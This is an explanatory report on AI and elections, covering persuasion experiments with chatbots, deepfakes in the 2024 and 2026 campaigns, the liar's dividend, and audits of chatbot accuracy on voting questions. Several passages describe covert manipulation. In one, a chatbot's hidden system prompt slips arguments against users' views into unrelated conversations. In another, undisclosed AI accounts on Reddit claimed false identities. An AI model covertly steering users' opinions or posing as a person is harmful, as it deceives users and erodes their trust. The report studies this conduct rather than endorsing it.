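The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation. They were one point more persuasive, but that could easily have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

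The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half over each one, while an unrestricted model wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and the estimated difference from the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

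Language models make far more arguments than people do, but the arguments do not seem to be of a new kind. The models' advantage may be smaller where it is difficult to present so many, as in a spoken conversation. The experiment also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in text or begin typing while the other person was writing. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap.

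Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If that holds outside the experiment, the people who build and run chatbots have much more influence over the accuracy of AI persuasion than listeners do.

Most of the effect faded. In 2025, conversations with GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of their effect after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting change of two points from a single conversation is still impressive, and it suggests that participants had not just given the answers they thought the researchers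 wanted. But a campaign cannot count on much of the effect remaining after half a year.

### From opinions to votes, petitions and donations

Changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. To test a real decision, the researchers behind the debating experiments compared an AI model with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or the AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type their appeals, which is probably not how they usually raise money. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

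*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured a slightly more political outcome, whether people signed petitions. Models urged 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

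The methods that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects may still be moderately related.

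Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's beliefs, and an experiment that measured only beliefs would not detect this.

Voters' preferences between candidates are harder to move. In late summer 2024, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People whose chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by about two to four points out of 100. (Science News attributes the larger effect to the pro-Trump chatbot, but Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, attribute it to the pro-Harris one.) In similar experiments before the 2025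 elections in Canada and Poland, the effect was about ten points.

These are changes in how warmly people felt about a candidate. Few of the American participants changed how they planned to vote, and the effect had weakened a month later. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made them more wary or more willing to go along. The experiment therefore can't show how a chatbot would affect voters who had asked it for help with something unrelated, such as a recipe.

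### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Covert persuasion is much harder to study, partly because people object to it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments and found that 43% claimed the writer had a particular identity, such as trauma counsellor or immigrant. Forum members gave some of the accounts marks for changing someone's view. However, the study had no control group, and members of that forum have chosen to have their views challenged, so the marks are weak evidence about anyone else.

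In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a controlled test of stealth persuasion with participants' consent. In stealth persuasion, a chatbot argues for a position without the user asking for it or being told about it. The paper opens with an example from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

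One group kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks. A second group used a chatbot with a changed system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The new prompt told it to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to use only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

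Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot. On that measure, stealth persuasion gained one percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the overt conversation gained 21.

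The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income, because it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group had still never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it is easy to connect with jobs and money.

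Some users noticed that something was wrong. People with the altered chatbot were more likely than those with the ordinary one to call the service biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was small, a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. They did not use the chatbot any less during the experiment, but in ordinary life they could have switched to a competitor, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

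### How much of the gap is exposure?

Exposure means whether a message reaches a person at all, as distinct from how strongly it works on those it reaches. If stealth persuasion had no effect on the 40% who never met the subject, then the whole effect came from the other 60%:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person

Velez and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 0.068, because they count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The treatment raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divide the effect by 0.51.

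Both figures are far below 0.36. The overt conversation was about 10.6 times as effective as stealth persuasion, and failure to reach people accounts for a factor of only 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The remaining factor of about 6.4 must come from a weaker effect on the people it did reach. This is unsurprising, since a typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one.

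Stealth persuasion may also have looked weaker partly because its effect had more time to fade, as the effect of any argument does. People answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation, but they might have seen a stealth message weeks earlier. Among participants whose conversations gave an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. People who discussed money that day may differ from the rest, so this is only a hint, but it fits the fading in the other experiments.

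A similar calculation gives a rough idea of what overt persuasion could do to an election:

shift in the vote = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that remains

If one voter in twenty had an overt conversation that moved them by 21 points, the immediate average shift across all voters would be 0.05 × 21, or about one point. In the table, the effect fades as it did in the two British studies, to 40% of its initial size after one month and 15% after five to ten months.

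| Share of voters reached | Shift at once | After one month | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 10.5 points | 4.2 points | 1.6 points |

Even these figures are probably too high for a real election. The 21 points come from a policy that few people have firm views on, and nearly everyone heard arguments against their own position. A campaign would waste some of its conversations on people who already agreed with it. Its opponents could use chatbots too, and if they reached as many people with equal success, the two efforts would roughly cancel out. But a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week, so that little of the effect faded before the vote.

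Reaching people is also the main expense. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of getting the voter's attention. An LLM therefore saves a campaign about a quarter to a half of its money, even though the persuasion itself is almost free. Fake news sites were similar, in that cheap text still left the operator paying for everything else.

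People occasionally raise politics with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Such percentages understate the share of people who raise politics, because one person has many conversations. On the experimental service, only 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, but that came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants. Some people will have had several, so we cannot tell how many had at least one, but the share could still be well above one in twenty.

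Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if chatbots were as persuasive in everyday life as in experiments, someone should have noticed the effects by now. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass conversion. It is a weaker challenge to predictions of half-point shifts, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A half-point shift could decide a close election without anyone being able to identify it afterwards.

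### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far about persuasion in ordinary use, but it covered only one issue, basic income, with one method over one short period. Several features probably made persuasion easier than usual. Politicians rarely discuss basic income, so people's views on it should be easier to change than their views on abortion or immigration. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and they changed the service midway to bring up economics more often. We should therefore expect a similar attempt on a prominent issue to achieve even less.

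Other features of the study put the chatbot at a disadvantage. Its instructions kept it brief and polite, as stealth requires, and the researchers did not use any of the post-training that had made models more persuasive in Britain. Most participants never used the stronger of the two available models, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with overt conversations, it had moved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the default, DeepSeek V3.2. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

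The experiment lasted eight weeks, but people may use the same chatbot for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time, but they were a poor test of this because two-thirds of the group had still not encountered the subject after five weeks. People who were likely to encounter it more often did not change their minds more, although that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect from repetition. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so the experiment does not show whether the effects of repeated messages wear off as quickly as those of single ones. It also did not measure actions, which did not follow attitudes closely in the petition experiments.

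The most important gap concerns subjects that users bring up themselves. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the overt conversation about basic income. A chatbot will seldom get the chance to steer a conversation about holiday plans towards politics, but when a user asks about a political subject directly, whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions can slant the answer without having to change the subject.

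## Have AI-made falsehoods changed elections?

Nobody has shown that an AI-made falsehood changed the result of an election. Reviewers of the 2024 elections found far less AI-made misinformation than forecasters had predicted. The American midterms of November 2026 had many more AI-made advertisements, but no one has measured their effect on the vote. Large effects therefore look unlikely, but a shift of a fraction of a percentage point, enough to decide a close race, remains possible.

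### Forecasts and reviews of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", in which deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud might flood voters. A deepfake is an AI-made recording or picture of someone doing or saying something they did not. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports that commentators expected a "disinformation nightmare". *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

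Simon and Altay also collected the reviews that followed.

| Where | What reviewers counted | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | The same | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
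| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Under 1% |

Most of the misinformation was of older kinds, such as real pictures with false captions and plain assertions about rigged voting machines.

These counts are more reliable for fake pictures and voices than for AI-written text. A fact-checker can often tell that a video is synthetic, but a false post about mail-in ballots looks much the same whether a person or an LLM wrote it. Some of the "ordinary" misinformation of 2024 could therefore have come from language models. The reviews are good evidence that deepfakes did not dominate the elections, but weaker evidence about the role of LLM-written text.

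Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came closer to asking what AI had added. In *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found that half of the uses of AI were not deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. This suggests that AI made little difference, although some people who could have hired an impersonator instead might not have bothered.

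### The argument from limited demand

Simon and Altay were already sceptical before the 2024 elections, and argue that the forecasts failed for reasons that will continue to hold. Their argument has four main premises, and newer uses of AI cast more doubt on some than on others.

Simon and Altay first argue that making falsehoods cheaper to produce matters only where people want more of them than they can find. Anyone can already invent a story or put a false caption on an old photograph, and the internet holds a great deal of low-quality content that nobody reads. They accept one exception, the data void, which is a subject on which little reliable material exists yet.

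Realistic video is a harder case. It was always easy to say that a candidate took a bribe, but few people could produce a convincing recording of it. Simon and Altay reply that crude fakes are usually good enough and that the source matters more than the quality, so a blurry phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger. Some evidence from commercial advertising supports them. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test of 20 advertisements on 3,000 Americans, in which AI-made ones were nearly indistinguishable from human-made ones but did worse on a measure that predicts short-term sales. So looking real is not enough to make an advertisement persuasive. But the test was about selling products, whereas a fake recording of a bribe would have to make people believe that the bribe happened.

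The second premise is that attention is scarce. Voters already see more political messages than they can absorb, and most get their news from a few sources they trust. AI-run accounts could in principle get around this by befriending people one at a time, but most known networks of fake accounts reached hardly anyone. The Iranian operation that placed articles in real outlets is better evidence against the premise. Simon and Altay write that generative AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but these operators used ChatGPT to help them get into publications that readers already trusted. They still had to get past an editor, which limits how widely the method can be used.

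The third premise concerns demand for falsehoods. Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on misinformation and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who look for it. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. If most readers of falsehoods already agree with them, extra falsehoods will change few minds. This premise fits websites and social media well but chatbots badly, because someone who asks a chatbot where a candidate stands on taxes may get a false answer without looking for one.

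Finally, campaigns of every kind change few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and ran nine new ones. Both sets showed an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on feelings about the candidates.

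Conversations with chatbots have had larger effects than this in experiments, even on views of candidates, but the participants had agreed to take part. A Republican operative told Axios in April 2026 that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were on the way (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Such calls would not require voters to consult a chatbot, but they would be a cheaper form of campaign contact, which has had an average effect of about zero when humans do it. To have much effect, AI callers would have to be considerably more persuasive than human callers have been, and voters could still hang up on them.

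Together, the premises make a strong case that outsiders using cheap text will struggle to swing an election. They apply less to candidates and parties, who can buy an audience. Television advertising reaches people who weren't looking for falsehoods, so only the premise that campaigns have weak effects gives reason to doubt that it could swing an election.

### The American midterms of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI-made advertisements throughout the campaign. The first two counts below come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In the last row, the spending comes from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the number of advertisements comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

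| Count | Advertisements found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |

The project's figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presents the increase as part of a flood of disinformation. The count does not support that description, because it includes any advertisement that AI tools generated or enhanced, whether or not it deceived anyone. Many of the advertisements relied on humour and exaggeration, according to Amos's *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (2026). Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator.

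One of the nastier advertisements showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A viewer might take this as a caricature or as real footage, and a label would have helped them tell which it was. In September, 69% of the advertisements the project had found carried no notice that AI had been used, and these unlabelled advertisements accounted for 78% of the spending.

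The counts are also too low. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* quotes co-director Michael Franz as saying that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. Some of the growth since 2024 might come from journalists looking harder for these advertisements, but a rise from $50,000 to $137 million is too large for that to be the main reason.

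Most of the $137 million was presumably spent on showing the advertisements, since AI has made them cheap to produce. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put spending on all political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the AI-made advertisements found by early September accounted for less than 5% of total spending.

Republican candidates and groups paid for 83% of the AI-made advertising that the project had found by September, and Democratic ones paid for 14%. A year earlier, *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier, 2025) had suggested that AI could give a systematic advantage to a party that exploited it, and that the Republicans looked ready to do so. The Republicans then lost badly. Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters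 but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes had targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. Pratt and Hilton lost their races.

The results do not show whether the advertisements worked. The president was unpopular, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm anyway. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, or slightly better if some viewers found them off-putting. To find out, researchers would need to know how similar candidates did without AI-made advertisements in otherwise similar races.

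Only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew Research Center finding reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Bode and Groome also cite an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, in which 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of these political queries were for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer were for advice on whom to vote for.

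Pew's 8% understates how many people received AI-written information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their percentages aren't closely comparable. But Simon and Altay's point about scarce attention applies poorly to these summaries, because they appear without anyone choosing to consult a chatbot.

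### Why small effects are hard to detect

It is hard to tell whether a fake changed an election's result, because nobody can rerun the election without it and other things influence voters at the same time. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fake recording that appeared to show the pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud spread widely, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes. But *Don't Panic Yet* points out that many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both why the recording spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won.

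Even an ideal experiment would struggle. Suppose researchers could choose at random which races had AI-made falsehoods and which did not, with n races in each group. If forecasts of the winning margin typically miss by σ points, the standard error of the estimated effect, which measures how far chance alone is likely to throw it off, is:

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

With a typical miss of 5 points and 50 races in each group, the estimate would have a standard error of one point, or a margin of error of about two points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,600 races in each group, but the House of Representatives has only 435 seats.

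Much smaller effects can matter in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If a fake video had reached 2% of Florida's voters and changed the vote of one in fifty of them, it would have changed about 2,400 votes. That is 0.04% of the electorate, which is more than enough to change the winner but too small for any poll to detect.

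It therefore matters whether studies have merely failed to detect an effect or have shown that any effect is tiny. An estimate of zero, give or take a tenth of a point, is evidence of a tiny effect at most, but we can learn very little from an estimate of zero, give or take five points. Most reviews of the 2024 elections counted AI-made items instead of estimating an effect on votes. Those counts are still useful, because a falsehood that few people saw cannot have changed many votes directly. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls and results would probably have shown it. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtler ones, which seems right for 2024.

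The margin of victory can sometimes show whether a fake changed the winner, even when its effect on votes is unknown. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes, against 29% for her nearest rival. The video may have kept some of her supporters at home, but it could not plausibly have kept enough of them home to cost her the election.

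### The liar's dividend

AI-made fakes could also do harm by giving people a reason to doubt real evidence. Dishonest people can then dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of a large crowd meeting her plane. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed that people were calling a real image fake after the public had spent months hearing warnings about fake ones.

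The liar's dividend exists even when voters reason well. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a politician takes bribes, and then a video appears of them taking one. If such a video is 50 times more likely to appear when the politician is guilty than when they are innocent, you should now be about 93% sure of their guilt. If easy forgery makes the video only five times more likely to appear when they are guilty, you should be about 56% sure. A guilty politician benefits from this lower certainty even if nobody forges a video of them.

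In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants saw reports of real misconduct by politicians, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. Both kinds raised support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent.

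The denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. Readers of a written report have to trust the reporter, whereas people who watch a video feel that they have seen the misconduct for themselves. But Schiff and colleagues had their results by 2023, before most people had seen convincing AI-made video. The experiments need repeating, because denials may work better against video as viewers learn how easy it is to fake.

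The experiments found no fall in people's general trust in the media after a politician's false denial. Seeing a deepfake may damage that trust more. In a small German experiment that *Don't Panic Yet* describes, people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But they saw only one short video, and the researchers didn't check whether their doubts lasted.

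Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to the liar's dividend, because politicians have always found excuses that partisans would accept. Investigators can also compare a disputed recording with other footage and witness accounts, as journalists did with Harris's crowd. That method is much less useful for a private conversation recorded on only one phone. Chatbots are little help either. Ahmed reports that most of the popular chatbots he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested in 2026 could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

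It is still unclear whether any of this has lowered trust across a whole society. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans trust elite institutions less and less as judges of what is true, and that AI is making the decline worse. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of other causes. People might also respond to fakes by relying more on the few sources they already trust, which would help established newspapers and broadcasters. Simon and Altay add that alarming talk about AI and elections may reduce trust in democracy, so a campaign to warn voters about deepfakes could also reduce that trust.

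## Do chatbots mislead the people who ask them questions?

Chatbots mislead some people who ask them questions, though less often than some 2026 headlines suggested. In tests before the American midterms, they correctly answered most questions about how to vote and rejected nearly every well-known conspiracy theory about elections. They did much worse on questions about who was on the ballot at a particular address or about an accusation that had first appeared the day before. It is harder to say whether chatbots leave their users worse informed, because that depends on what those users would otherwise have read.

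### Three ways to get a false answer

A chatbot can invent an answer, repeat a bad source, or go along with a false premise in the question.

In tests by The Washington Post, Claude made up a contest between two real politicians (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). For an address in Wyoming, it listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as rivals for the US Senate, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

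Most chatbots can now search the web, which usually makes them less likely to invent facts. The program turns the question into a search query, fetches some of the pages it finds, and adds their text to the prompt before writing an answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, suggests that the benefit is large. When a model cited no sources, probably because it had not searched, about a third of its answers to voters' questions were complete, compared with 63% of all answers.

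But a chatbot that searches the web also depends on the accuracy of the pages it finds. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because the district was wrong on myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop," corrected the page.

Sometimes a user's question contains a false premise. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and a reader who believed them might ask a chatbot why Ukraine had bombed it. A chatbot that simply tried to be helpful would offer reasons, but all six chatbots in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) pointed out the mistake.

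### Is the error rate 5% or 48%?

Audits of what chatbots told American voters seem to contradict one another. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested questions about who may vote and when, where and how to do so, and found that 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate. But *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on the Post's tests under a line that cited "a nearly 48-percent error rate".

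The 48% is not an error rate. The Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. In 48% of cases the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% named the wrong one, so the share of all guides with a wrong district was:

(1 − 0.48) × 0.22 ≈ 0.11

Out of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 11 named the wrong one and 41 named the right one. That is a poor result, since every voter had a House race on the ballot, and the 11% does not include other mistakes, such as a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. But leaving something out is different from stating a falsehood. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often because they usually named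 no district, so an audit that counts only false statements favours chatbots that leave information out.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the questions. A state's registration deadline is the same for everyone and appears on many web pages. To name the candidates for a particular address, a chatbot has to match the address to a district on a map and then find an up-to-date list of candidates. For an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode named the wrong district and then described Steny Hoyer as that district's candidate, nine months after he announced his retirement.

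Chatbots can give accurate but incomplete answers. States United, a group that works on election administration, examined 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google in January and February 2026 and found no factual errors (*AI and Elections*, 2026). But 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete, mostly because of Arizona, where at least nine people had declared.

The unit of counting also matters. NPR describes research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited sources. States United cites a study for The New York Times that found unsupported answers at rates of 37% to 56%. Suppose that each claim has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim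 is then:

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

At the same error rate per claim, the chance of at least one error is 38% for an answer with four claims and 56% for one with seven. The two studies asked different questions, so the close match is partly luck, but both figures could describe the same product. Longer answers give a chatbot more chances to make a mistake, so a voter guide with dozens of names will look worse than a one-line answer about a deadline, even if each statement is equally reliable.

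Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also said that 90% of these answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but an answer could fail that test by citing one weak source even if all its facts were right.

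### Which mistakes could cost someone a vote?

The audits of chatbots' answers about voting rules agree more closely when we count only answers that were wrong or out of date. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots in October for a non-profit, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR report.

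| Audit | What it tested | Wrong or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Greene, reported by Bode and Groome | Time, place and manner of voting, and eligibility | 5% to 8% |
| States United | 402 answers, mostly about three states, early 2026 | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 answers in English about ten states, June 2026 | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group, reported by Bot Mutiny | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | 13.9% |

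The 12% is probably higher than a national figure would be, because de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users get. Another 16% of the answers were accurate but left out something a voter might need, so 71% were accurate and complete.

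Many of the mistakes concerned rules that had changed. In Arizona in 2026, voters whose signature did not match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. A voter who relied on it could have turned up on Tuesday 10 November, two days after the actual deadline. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

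Dewey Square judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. If the 8% of American adults who consulted a chatbot about the election had each asked one such question, about 0.5% of adults would have received a misleading answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, since most people already know when the election is and many would have seen the right information elsewhere. The errors could still change the winner of a very close race, but only if they fell mainly on one side's supporters.

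Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. In Dewey Square's data, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about voting, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, 89% of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Muse Spark.

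All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more exceptions and deadlines. The share that were wrong or out of date rose from 12% to 18%. When asked in Spanish whether people in a given state could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English.

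Chatbots have become much more accurate since 2024. That year, expert testers rated 130 answers from several models for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and a majority of the testers judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message. In States United's first round of tests, in autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors. Both rates fell to zero in the second round a few months later, though that round covered three states instead of six, which may account for some of the drop.

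### Familiar conspiracy theories and fake pictures

Chatbots are better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at explaining election law. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote leading questions about disputed claims, for example that noncitizens vote in large numbers or that voting machines are insecure. The models refuted 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish. Of the 300 in each language, they endorsed 4 in English and 7 in Spanish, and hedged on most of the rest.

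Muse Spark and Gemini hedged most. The models also did worse on general worries than on specific allegations that journalists had already investigated. Five of the six failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Some hedging there is reasonable, because the state ordered a new congressional election in 2019 after finding that a political operative had run an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots.

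The Brennan Center tested six chatbots with false claims from the social media feeds of people who deny election results. Ahmed reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even when the testers pressed. The chatbots still made small errors. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but it added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

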